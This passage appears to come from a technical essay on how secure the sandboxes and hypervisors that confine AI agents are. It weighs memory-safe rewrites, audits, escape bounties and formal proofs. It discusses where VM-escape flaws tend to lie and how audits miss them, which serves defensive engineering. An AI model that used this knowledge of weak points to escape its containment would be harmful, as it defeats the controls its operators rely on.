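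This argument works better for a product's total number of flaws than for an isolation boundary. On these figures, between 14% and 29% of the original flaws would remain five years after developers stopped writing new C, and an attacker may need only one. The decay also depends on people continuing to search for flaws, and code that developers keep modifying never ages in the way the argument requires. The lifetime estimates include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

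Google's own practice is less strict than its argument. Its developers replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, and in 2026 they announced a Rust DNS parser for the Pixel 10's modem. Jacobs says they chose the DNS parser because it reads complicated data from untrusted sources and was separate enough to replace without changing decades of other modem code. Emulated disks and network cards fit the same description, so a VMM's devices are good candidates for replacement whatever their age.

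### Other explanations for the difference

Some of Android's improvement might be due to differences between Rust and C code other than the language. The Rust code is newer, the people who wrote it may be better programmers, and attackers have had less time to study it.

According to Google's own figures, new code has several times as many flaws per line as old code. Nearly all of Android's Rust code is recent, so its age alone should have made Rust look worse.

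Firefox provides the best test of how often programmers introduce vulnerabilities in C++ and in Rust. In *Grading on a Curve*, Tracey and Goldberg studied parts of the browser that Mozilla had replaced with Rust versions that did the same job. They read the history of each known vulnerability by hand to find the commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced it. Across six components, 49 of 10,740 C++ commits (0.46%) had introduced a vulnerability, compared with 14 of 15,455 Rust commits (0.09%), a fivefold difference.

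They then fitted a curve relating contributors' experience to their chance of introducing a vulnerability. For a first-time contributor's commit, the curve gives a 4% chance in C++ and 0.06% in Rust, a ratio of about 70. The margin of error on that ratio runs from about 30 to 170, and the ratio depends on the shape of curve they chose, so the fivefold difference is more reliable. They also found that the Rust projects attracted more newcomers than the C++ ones, so it is unlikely that Rust had simply kept out all but a select few.

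Their data also suggest that the language explains the lower rate in Rust. At least 87% of the C++ vulnerabilities were memory errors, and without them the C++ rate would be at most about 0.06% per commit, close to the rate for all Rust flaws. Better programmers should have made fewer mistakes of every kind, but the difference between the two versions is about what one would expect if Rust had removed the memory errors and changed little else. The counts are small, though, at roughly six flaws against fourteen, and some of the Rust flaws would not have counted as vulnerabilities in C++.

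An obvious weakness of the Firefox study is that the Rust developers were rewriting existing C++ code, and a second attempt usually benefits from the first. The earlier code can't have helped them avoid every vulnerability, since three of those in the Rust versions had also existed in the C++ originals.

Less time under attack is harder to rule out as an explanation for Rust's low count of known flaws. Suppose the average line of Rust in Android is two years old. If flaws survive for 2.5 years on average, people would already have found about 55% of them, and adding the rest would less than double the count. But this assumes that people search Rust as hard as they search C, and they may search it less because they expect to find fewer flaws.

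*FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft team used AI tools to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, which practically every Rust program uses. Some of these bugs could cause memory errors in programs with no unsafe code of their own. Since even such widely used code had these bugs, the figure of 0.2 per million lines is probably too low for Rust in general.

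But the same tools also find more flaws in C. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in October 2026 that AI tools were finding "a tremendous number of vulnerabilities" in all the software he had seen that had not been formally verified. Densities measured before 2026 are therefore probably too low for both languages. Even if a more thorough search found a hundred times as many memory errors in Android's Rust, the density would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the historical figure for C and C++.

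The language is therefore probably the main cause of the fall in memory errors, although Google acknowledges that parallel work on making its older code safer may have contributed to Android's results. The size of the effect is much less certain, since Firefox had a fivefold drop in all vulnerabilities, while Google claims a thousandfold drop in memory errors alone for Android. Both figures also come from products that are not hypervisors.

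### Official guidance, and hardening the C that remains

In June 2025 CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published joint guidance in favor of memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls adopting them "the most comprehensive mitigation against this class of vulnerabilities". SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* lists Rust, Go, Java, C#, Swift, Python and Ruby among the languages the guidance names.

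The agencies recommend replacing software one module at a time rather than rewriting everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* summarizes the obstacles they acknowledge, such as old components that are hard to separate, slower communication between languages, and essential libraries that exist only in C. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes their remark that languages that aren't memory-safe sometimes "remain practical necessities". Their guidance doesn't add new measurements to those from Android and Firefox.

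Where a full move isn't practical, developers can make C and C++ safer. The main methods would each treat the 100-byte message differently:

- A bounds-checked library replaces the raw copy with a container that knows its own size, so it would stop the program much as Rust does. It protects only the code that uses it, and it usually does nothing about the buffer that the device released too early.
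- With memory tagging, the processor gives each small block of memory a tag and expects any pointer to that block to have the same tag. The copy would normally fail when it reached a block that belonged to another object. Arm's version has only 16 possible tags, so a stray pointer sometimes matches by chance. It also misses an overflow from one field of an object into the next, because both have the same tag.
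- CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds the limits of the permitted memory into every pointer, and the processor checks them at each use. The copy would fail at the 65th byte. Software needs recompiling and sometimes altering for CHERI, and few processors support it. Catching the use of released memory takes extra work by the software that manages memory.

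Hardening can protect against memory errors that the language doesn't prevent. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, puts inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory. When the Rust image library overflowed its buffer, the program hit one of these pages and crashed, which made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped the developers find it.

Google (2024) argues that hardening code in unsafe languages keeps reducing performance and requiring effort while leaving the underlying errors in place. This is a fair criticism of relying on hardening alone, but Google still uses it. Google (2025) proposes an industry standard that would specify the protection a product must achieve and leave the method open. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) acknowledges that neither a safe language nor added protection for an unsafe one is complete protection. Hardening is the only one of the two approaches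 available this year to somebody running millions of lines of C.

### Which boundaries have changed language

By late 2026 most of the newer VMMs were in Rust, while the kernel code beneath them was still in C:

| Software | What it does | Main language |
|---|---|---|
| crosvm | VMM | Rust |
| Firecracker | VMM | Rust |
| Cloud Hypervisor | VMM | Rust |
| OpenVMM, from Microsoft | VMM | Rust |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | Go |
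| QEMU | VMM | C, with experimental Rust versions of a few devices |
| KVM | Hypervisor inside the Linux kernel | C |

The first five are new products written in a safe language, not translations of older C programs, and operators who wanted the benefit had to switch to them. This resembles Google's approach of writing new code in a safe language, except that anyone who keeps using QEMU still runs the old code.

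Developers can also replace C code one component at a time. Edera, which sells a competing isolation product, needed only QEMU's file-sharing component and rewrote it in Rust. The company explains in *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* that it did so because C code that interprets a guest's data is especially prone to memory errors. Edera benefits from making QEMU look bad, but the Android and Firefox figures support this claim.

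The hypervisor has changed least in the move to memory-safe languages. Android, the strongest example in favour of Rust, protects its virtual machines with pKVM, a version of KVM whose core is also written in C. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists five critical flaws in pKVM that could let an attacker gain privileges. The article doesn't say how many were memory errors, so they aren't evidence against C, but Android's falling vulnerability totals don't mean that its hypervisor is free of serious flaws.

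The invented densities from the first section show how much the remaining C could matter. They implied 1.65 expected reachable flaws for a Firecracker guest, 0.25 of them in the VMM, and a 19% chance that the guest would find none. If Rust removed 70% of the VMM's flaws, in line with the old Microsoft and Chrome shares, the VMM's expected flaws would fall to 0.075 and the guest's chance of finding no reachable flaw would rise to 23%. If developers could also achieve that reduction in KVM and the rest of the kernel, the chance would be 61%.

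Linux has begun to accept Rust, but slowly and mostly in peripheral code such as drivers. Vander Stoep reports that Android's version of Linux 6.12 was its first with Rust support and included its first production Rust driver. A driver for a phone component doesn't make the KVM code that a guest can reach any safer. Operators who choose a Rust VMM for their agents will still rely on C in the most privileged part of the boundary for years.

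## The case for code that has been examined for years

Some engineers would rather trust the C in KVM than a new hypervisor in Rust. KVM has been part of Linux since 2007, and capable people have searched it for flaws ever since. A small codebase or a memory-safe language is a reason to expect few flaws, but on this view a long record of attack and review is better evidence because it comes from examining the program itself. Examination can also remove logic errors, which a memory-safe language does not prevent.

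Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this reasoning to its own products in 2026. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude runs code for claude.ai users inside gVisor. Because gVisor and seccomp had withstood well-resourced attackers since long before AI agents existed, the engineers spent their review time before the launch mainly on the newer parts they had built around them. The company reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, while its most serious incident involved a network proxy it had written itself. It advises other developers to "be wary of custom components".

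Review time is better spent on new code than on old code. If flaws survive for 2.5 years on average, as Google's figures for Android and Chromium imply, code unchanged since 2018 would retain about 4% of its original flaws. A reviewer would then find roughly 25 times as many flaws in an hour on new code as in an hour on the old code, if both were equally easy to read.

gVisor's good record at Anthropic is weaker evidence that gVisor is strong. An attacker who can get data out through a proxy has no need to break gVisor, so it may have held up partly because there were easier targets nearby. There is also a danger that every company reasons the same way and leaves the old components for somebody else to check.

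### Many eyes, if they are looking

The best-known version of the argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay about how volunteers built Linux, he claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that people bring different knowledge to a program, so a bug that baffles one of them will be obvious to another.

A flaw is less likely to go unnoticed if many people actually read the code. If each of *k* readers independently has a chance *p* of noticing the flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is $(1-p)^k$. With *p* at 5%, fifty readers would all miss it about 8% of the time, and two readers would both miss it about 90% of the time.

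But *k* is the number of people who read that part of the code with security in mind, which can be tiny even when millions run the program. Raymond was writing mainly about ordinary bugs, which testers run into by using the software. Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out two decades earlier that normal use doesn't expose a flaw that allows unwanted access. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes a flaw that had been in KVM since 2010, in code for an optional feature that one security specialist said had received minimal review. KVM's age and popularity were therefore poor guides to how well people had examined that code.

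### What each kind of audit covers

In a line-by-line review, a person reads the code and asks what a hostile guest could do with each value the guest controls. This is the most direct way to find logic errors, because the reader can compare what the code does with what it is supposed to do. But reviewers get tired, and they are more likely to miss flaws that depend on the exact timing of two threads or on code in two distant files.

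In a commissioned audit, a client pays a security firm to examine agreed components for a fixed amount of time. The firm's staff usually combine reading with automated tools. As outsiders, they are less likely to share the developers' assumptions, but the contract limits how much code they can examine. At the reading speed assumed earlier, two auditors working for four weeks could read most of Firecracker but less than 3% of QEMU.

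Fuzzing suits virtual devices well because a device accepts a stream of requests that a program can generate. The fuzzer takes the guest's place and sends a device, such as a virtual disk, huge numbers of malformed requests. Testers usually build the device's code with a sanitizer, which reports invalid memory accesses as the program runs. Many fuzzers also record which lines each input runs, then make variations of the inputs that reached new lines. Fuzzing finds memory errors triggered by combinations of requests that no reviewer would think to try. It can't find flaws in code that the inputs never reach, and it easily misses logic errors, since a disk may return another customer's data without crashing.

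A bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find rather than for their time. Participants choose their own methods and what to ignore. They can spend months on one idea, which a commissioned auditor rarely can. The sponsor learns about successful attacks but usually not how many people tried, for how long, or which code they looked at.

### What an audit report should state

A buyer who hears that a boundary "has been audited" can't tell which of these things happened, or how thoroughly. A useful audit report identifies the exact version of the code examined. AWS (2026) lists Firecracker 1.13.0 as the first version affected by the out-of-bounds write in its PCI code, so even a perfect audit of an earlier version would not have found it. The report should also list which components the auditors examined and which they left out. An audit of Firecracker alone, for instance, leaves out KVM and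 the host's network code.

It should also give the reviewer-hours and the number of reviewers, because reviewers differ in skill. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares detection techniques by flaws found per hour, and uses a class of graduate students because one unusually strong or weak participant could distort the result.

Code coverage matters most when an audit finds nothing. For fuzzing, coverage is the share of the code that ran on the test inputs, and for human review it is the share that somebody read. *Drishti* (2026), an audit of software for 5G phone networks, is unusually open about its gaps. It lists 58 places to check for one suspicious code pattern. The auditors reviewed five and confirmed no flaws, so a summary that reported only "no flaws confirmed" would have hidden 53 unchecked places. For another pattern, a search returned 983 matches,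 and the auditors postponed all of them because the results were too noisy. *Drishti* also acknowledges that it can't total the hours spent, because its early records did not capture the operators' time consistently.

An audit makes a boundary safer only if developers fix the flaws it finds, so a report should count suspected flaws, confirmed flaws and fixes separately. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a running count from the security firm's work on 70 open-source projects, lists 2,036 potential bugs. Developers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were pending. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) calls the share of identified flaws that developers have fixed "remediation coverage". The 466 merged fixes cover 23% of the total, but that total includes reports closed as invalid or for other reasons, so the share of real flaws fixed is probably higher.

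### Buying examination with prizes

Two recent programs paid outsiders to attack the kind of boundary that now confines AI agents. Google opened one of them, kvmCTF, in June 2024 to test KVM, the hypervisor it uses in Android and Google Cloud. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists the rewards, and Dark Reading's *Google Opens $250K Bug Bounty Contest for VM Hypervisor* adds some of the rules. Participants reserve time on a physical machine that runs a single guest and try to attack the host from inside that guest.

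Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes for agents, ran the other program. Its sandbox runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and a firewall on the host controls what the microVM can contact. Vercel (2026) assumes that the customer's code is fully hostile and controls the guest kernel. The company offered up to $1 million over two weeks to anyone who could get past either the microVM or the firewall.

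| | kvmCTF | Vercel's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From June 27, 2024 | August 18 to September 1, 2026, or until the money ran out |
| Target | KVM in the host kernel | The microVM boundary and the host's network controls |
| Top reward | $250,000 for a full escape | $50,000 for reading or changing another customer's data |
| Other rewards | $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the access to host memory; $20,000 for denial of service | $1,000 to $50,000, depending on severity |
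| Excluded | Known flaws, and flaws that start in QEMU | Container escapes that reach only the guest kernel |
| Payment rule | First successful submission only, with no extra reward for intermediate steps | Per report, limited to one root cause |

Both programs require a demonstration. Vercel doesn't pay for findings based on static analysis alone, which examines code without running it. For some of its lower rewards, Google offers a host with a kernel sanitizer enabled, and participants can use the sanitizer's report of a memory error as proof. These rules keep out speculative reports, but they also discourage researchers who have found a real flaw but can't turn it into an attack.

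Google also designed kvmCTF to avoid learning privately about flaws in software that its competitors use. Participants give Google the details only after the Linux developers have released a fix.

Dark Reading found no submissions to kvmCTF when it reported on the program's launch. Two years later, kvmCTF paid its top reward of $250,000 to Hyunwoo Kim for the flaw from 2010, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026). A large prize can evidently draw attention to code that others have neglected. Vercel paid its maximum of $50,000 to another researcher, Paulos Yibelo, for a flaw that iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places in the host kernel's networking code, outside both KVM and Firecracker. Because kvmCTF covers only KVM, it would not have paid for that flaw, and even an unclaimed prize would not have been evidence about the code that forwards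 an agent's packets.

An unclaimed prize can also mean that nobody tried. At the ZeroDay Cloud contest in December 2025, the organizers offered $4.5 million and paid $320,000. OpenNET's *На соревновании ZeroDay Cloud продемонстрировано 11 успешных атак на Redis, PostgreSQL, MariaDB*, a report in Russian, notes that nobody entered an attack on Docker or on containerd, a program that runs containers. The contest therefore did not test the security of either one.

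The size of the reward also matters, since a researcher may have better offers. After Vercel's payment, an engineer quoted by Cybernews claimed on social media that the flaw could have sold for $1 million on the underground market. That figure doesn't come from an actual sale, but sponsors have to compete with such offers. Amazon Web Services helped sponsor the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, which let the organizers raise the reward for Firecracker flaws, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026).

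### Estimating what an audit left behind

Even a well-documented audit lists only the flaws the auditors found. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many flaws the auditors missed. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with the example of a researcher who catches some frogs, marks and releases them, and then checks how many frogs in the next catch have marks.

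For software, two teams examine the same version of the code without sharing their results. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it was equally good at finding the other flaws, its 15 are about half of everything there is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

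Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws that the first and second teams found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain.

Geer recommends a slightly different formula, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, which gives 29.5. The counts are small, so the uncertainty matters more than this correction. The formula's usual standard error is about 3.4 here, so a rough 95% range for the number of remaining flaws is 0 to 11.

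*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way for a company to make this estimate with its own staff. A code-review team looks for flaws but doesn't fix them, and a testing team then searches the same code. The estimate applies only to code that stays the same, so it may be of little use to a team that adds flaws faster than the reviewers find them.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. The method assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team missed as one it found. In reality both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The same results could come from a program with 40 flaws:

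| | In the program | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard flaws | 24 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| All flaws | 40 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The teams would again report 20, 15 and 10, and the formula would give the same estimate of 5 remaining flaws, when the true number is 15, of which 14 are hard to find. Flaws that neither team's methods could detect would not affect the estimate. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one team concentrates on the disk and the other on the network card, because they will then have few findings in common.

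Bug bounties could supply some of the data for such estimates, since a second person independently finding the same flaw counts as a recapture. But kvmCTF pays only for the first successful submission, so the second finder has little reason to report the flaw.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a fixed total to estimate. He argues from Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can answer a non-trivial question about the behavior of every possible program. He concludes that undiscovered flaws are effectively unlimited, and recommends investing in fast patches and resilient systems. But the theorem is about all programs at once, so a particular program could still have only five flaws. Spring's definition of a vulnerability gives him a better argument, because it covers any violation of a security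 policy, including unwritten policies that change over time. The total can therefore rise when users start to expect more of the same code. A capture-recapture estimate makes sense only for the kinds of flaw that both teams were looking for.

### Old code against new code

A new program has had little examination, whatever its size. By Google's figures, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. At that rate, a new VMM of 50,000 lines would contain as many undiscovered flaws as a VMM of 370,000 lines that had gone unchanged for five years. The new VMM would lose much of the advantage of being small, at least for its first few years.

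Monty is a minimal Python interpreter that developers can use to run model-written code directly on the host. It is small and written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but hackers broke it within 48 hours in its first bounty round in April 2026, according to a summary by the aggregator Plushcap. This shows how quickly a new boundary can fail once outsiders seriously test it. It isn't evidence about Firecracker, because Monty has no virtual machine around it.

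Supporters of small code can reply that somebody can pay to have a small program examined completely now, instead of waiting years for it to receive the same attention. Suppose that each independent reading of the whole program finds half of the remaining flaws, as the second team appeared to do. Three readings would leave one-eighth of the flaws, close to the share that remains after five years by Google's figures. At 1,000 lines a day, three readings of 50,000 lines would take 150 working days. If a reviewer costs $2,000 a day, the readings would cost $300,000, less than a third of the sum Vercel offered in prizes. Three readings of QEMU at the same rates would cost $8.4 million.

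The assumption that each reading finds half is optimistic. In the example with 40 flaws, the second team found only one-eighth of the hard ones, and a third team using the same methods might do no better. Over the years, people with different tools and motives examine the code, and that variety is difficult to get from three similar audit contracts. Still, a buyer can check whether a complete audit took place, but nobody can look up how many people have carefully read a given file in the Linux kernel.

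The developers would also have to pay for new reviews as they add code. But a second team can read every change to a small program. Monty's developers did something similar after their first bounty, when they fixed the flaws, had the code audited again, and doubled the reward for the next round.

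## The case for machine-checked proof

Three careful readings of a small program can all miss the same flaw. Formal verification, or machine-checked proof, can rule out every flaw that would violate a program's written specification. It is the closest anyone has come to the complete analysis that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972. Until recently, though, only small programs were practical to verify. Every proof also depends on assumptions that people still have to judge.

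### How to prove isolation

A verification project needs four things. The specification states in mathematical terms what the code must do. A model of the machine describes how each instruction or statement changes memory. The proof shows, one logical step at a time, that the code always meets the specification when it runs on that machine. A small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

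Take a simple isolation property: no action of guest A changes memory assigned to guest B. In symbols, for every state *s* that the machine can reach and every action *a* that guest A can take,

$$\text{mem}_B(\text{step}(s, a)) = \text{mem}_B(s)$$

where $\text{step}(s, a)$ is the state after the action and $\text{mem}_B$ is the contents of B's memory.

A tester can try only some of these states and actions. A proof has to cover all of them, which usually takes an invariant, a condition that stays true however long the system runs. Here it concerns A's translation table, which the processor uses to turn the addresses in A's programs into real locations. The table divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages, and the invariant is that A's table lists only pages that belong to A. The proof then has three parts:

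- The invariant is true when the machine starts.
- If the invariant is true before an action, it is still true afterwards.
- While the invariant is true, nothing A does can change B's memory.

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that researchers automatically checked the first two parts for simplified models of the hypervisors Xen and ShadowVisor.

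The second part usually takes the most work, because it applies to every operation the hypervisor offers. Suppose a guest can ask the hypervisor to add a page to its table. A simplified version in Rust might look like this:

```rust
fn map_page(hv: &mut Hypervisor, guest: usize,
            addr: usize, page: usize) -> bool {
    if hv.owner[page] != guest {
        return false;
    }
    hv.table[guest][addr] = page;
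    true
}
```

If the programmer forgets to check the owner, A can ask for one of B's pages and then write to it. The Rust compiler would accept the faulty version, because the hypervisor writes only to its own table. But nobody could complete the proof, because the invariant would no longer hold after this operation.

The version with the owner check still has a fault. If a guest asks for page 1,000,000 on a machine with fewer pages, Rust's bounds check stops the hypervisor, and every guest on the machine stops with it. The isolation proof would not reveal this, since a stopped hypervisor doesn't change any guest's memory. Ruling it out requires a separate proof that the code has no runtime errors.

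A proof for a real hypervisor has to cover many more cases. The hypervisor writes to memory on A's behalf, lets devices write to memory directly, and reassigns B's pages when B shuts down. On a machine with several processors, one could change a page's owner just after another has checked it. The hypervisor needs a lock to prevent this, and the proof has to show that the lock works.

Keeping B's data secret requires a further proof. The 2015 survey describes a Coq proof, about an idealized hypervisor, that distinguishes three properties. Write isolation is the property described above. Read isolation means that no guest operating system can read memory it doesn't own. OS isolation means that a guest's behavior doesn't depend on the state of the others, which also rules out indirect leaks, such as A learning how much memory B is using from whether A's own request for a page fails.

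### seL4

Trustworthy Systems, a research group at the University of New South Wales, completed its first proof of seL4 in 2009. Like NOVA's core, seL4 is a small kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or the code that starts the machine. The researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line of C.

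The project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and research on new tools. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the verification alone at roughly 20 person-years.

The 2009 proof established functional correctness, meaning the C code does what its specification requires in every situation. This also ruled out crashes and unsafe operations. But it didn't establish isolation, since a kernel could follow a specification that lets one program read another's memory. The proof also depends on the C compiler, the unverified code and the hardware working correctly.

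Trustworthy Systems has since removed some of these gaps. Its *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists extensions of the proof to high-level security properties, system initialization, Intel processors and the Arm processor features that support virtual machines. The group also verified the compiled program. According to the blog microkerneldude, a buggy or malicious compiler could have introduced a security hole into correct C code, and the new proof removes this risk.

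Independent tests of compilers provide some evidence that verified software has fewer flaws in practice. The seL4 project quotes researchers who tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a proof of functional correctness. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find errors that produced wrong code. This is much better evidence than an unclaimed prize, because the researchers tried hard to find such errors and the same method found them in every other compiler they tested.

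### Verifying the core of a hypervisor

Verifying all of KVM at seL4's level of detail would take an enormous amount of work. Researchers at Columbia University avoided this in 2021 with SeKVM, a modified version of KVM for Arm processors. They moved control of guests' memory and processor state into a core of under 4,000 lines. The rest of KVM and Linux runs with less privilege and must request access from the core. The researchers then proved in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, that the core keeps guests' data confidential and intact even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM. Their first proof assumed that processors carry out memory operations in a simple order, which Arm processors don't always do. A later paper extended the proof to realistic Arm behavior.

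Android's pKVM also separates a small privileged core from the main Linux kernel, but researchers have verified much less of it. A team led from the University of Cambridge proved pKVM's memory allocator correct. Cambridge researchers also helped write a specification that runs alongside pKVM during tests to detect any difference in behavior. This makes the tests stricter, but they still cover only the cases they run. The five critical pKVM flaws that Android patched in March 2026 are therefore not evidence that a proof of isolation failed.

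Amazon Web Services has taken verification furthest in commercial use. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program beneath the main part of the Nitro hypervisor, which separates customers' virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The engine controls the translation tables, so even the rest of the hypervisor cannot reach a guest's memory unless the engine allows it (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). It runs on every cloud server type that uses Amazon's Graviton5 processor, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, which calls the code "minimalist" but gives no line count.

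AWS's engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted subset of Rust that they had defined mathematically in Isabelle/HOL. In December 2025 Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. A 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues at AWS raises this to about 330,000 and describes the main results:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification requires. It also finishes, never violates memory safety and never stops with a runtime error.
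- **Confidentiality.** Consider two runs of the machine that differ only in one guest's private data. An observer outside that guest must see the same thing in both runs, apart from information the guest is allowed to release.
- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged, much as in the example of guests A and B.

Mulligan adds that the engineers used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks work.

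Chong and colleagues describe what the proof covers more precisely than the company's announcements do. The proof covers the main requests for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility requests and some of the code that handles faults and interrupts. It doesn't yet cover PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to a guest. Because the proof covers only part of one component, Saidi's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is generous.

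AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. This matters because an outsider needs to read the specification to know what AWS has proved.

### What proof costs, and how Rust and AI change it

seL4's verification took about 2.7 person-years per thousand lines of verified C. At the same rate, Firecracker's 50,000 lines and KVM's 120,000 would take about 450 person-years, and QEMU's 1.4 million would take over 3,700. These figures are crude. Later teams don't have to repeat all of seL4's research, but large programs also have more interactions to reason about. Either way, it is easy to see why the Columbia researchers shrank the part that needed a proof before they started.

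A small core would be safer even without a proof. At the hypothetical density of 0.01 flaws per thousand lines, a core of 4,000 lines has 0.04 expected flaws, giving it a 96% chance of having none. If the density were ten times higher, that chance would fall to 67%, and a proof would be much more useful. Proof is therefore most useful when the code is already small but its quality is uncertain.

A memory-safe language reduces the work of proof further. In C, a proof has to establish that each pointer refers to a live object and that no other pointer can unexpectedly change it. The Rust compiler already guarantees this for safe code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe how their tool Aeneas uses these guarantees to translate Rust code into ordinary mathematical functions, which they then reason about in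 the proof assistant Lean.

They applied this to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Their 237,000 lines of Lean cover 16,700 lines of Rust, a ratio of 14 to 1 compared with seL4's 27 to 1. The projects proved different things about different kinds of program, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to Rust. AI agents wrote the proofs, while experts designed and reviewed the specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that test versions of Windows already use some of the verified code.

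In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger result with AlphaProof Code, a system in which several AI models share the work of verification. DeepMind's researchers used it to verify libsignal, the Signal messaging app's encryption library. They verified the compiled program for Arm processors, so they didn't have to trust the compiler.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how agents first wrote a Lean model of the processor's instructions, its memory and Linux processes. The researchers and agents then drafted specifications of the encryption, which led to about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's security. Another 5.3 million lines connected that reasoning to the individual instructions in the compiled program.

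The 6.5 million lines of Lean code depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. At 1,000 lines a day, one person could read those in 26 working days, though definitions of processor instructions would probably take longer to read than ordinary code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks and that agents marked about 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to check, which is more than all of Firecracker's code.

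| Project | Verified code | Lines of proof and models | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| Nitro Isolation Engine, 2026 | Part of a Rust program | 330,000 | – |
| SymCrypt, 2026 | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | – |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | Compiled libsignal | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

Four weeks is calendar time, so it is not comparable with 20 person-years of work. According to appgefahren's *Google DeepMind bestätigt Sicherheit des Signal-Protokolls*, a German-language report based on a *Wired* article, Google has not disclosed how much computing the project used, and the researchers could build on earlier proofs made without AI.

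A hypervisor would also be harder to verify in some ways. DeepMind's model describes a program running on Linux, but a hypervisor works below that level, so its model has to describe translation tables, interrupts and several processors acting at once. Somebody would have to write and check those descriptions first, although other projects could then reuse them.

Agents have reduced the work of writing proofs much faster than the work of writing specifications. DeepMind's researchers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, put most of their effort into specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

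Suppose, for illustration, that specifications and models account for a fifth of the effort in a traditional proof, and that agents do all the rest. Firecracker and KVM together would then take about 90 person-years instead of 450, still a lot for a boundary that changes every few months. A core of 4,000 lines would take about two person-years instead of eleven, which many companies could fund. AI may therefore make proof common for small cores well before anyone verifies a whole hypervisor and its devices.

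The effort a proof requires also depends on how often the code changes, because developers have to repair the proof after a change. The forum post *please measure verification burden* distinguishes this continuing work from the work of writing the initial proof. It warns against designing security around proofs nobody has the resources to produce, but also against ruling proof out without measuring the effort involved. Agents might help most with repairs, since they start from a proof that worked before the change. In a related task, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents helped move the verified CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks.

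### What can go wrong with a proof

A correct proof of the wrong specification can leave a serious flaw in place. In its slides, AWS (2026) claims "no logical errors in isolation enforcement", but the proof excludes only errors that violate the specification. If the specification mistakenly assigned the same memory page to two guests, code that followed it would be insecure.

Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found this kind of error in libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified parts. It reports two bugs in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, so its claims need independent confirmation.

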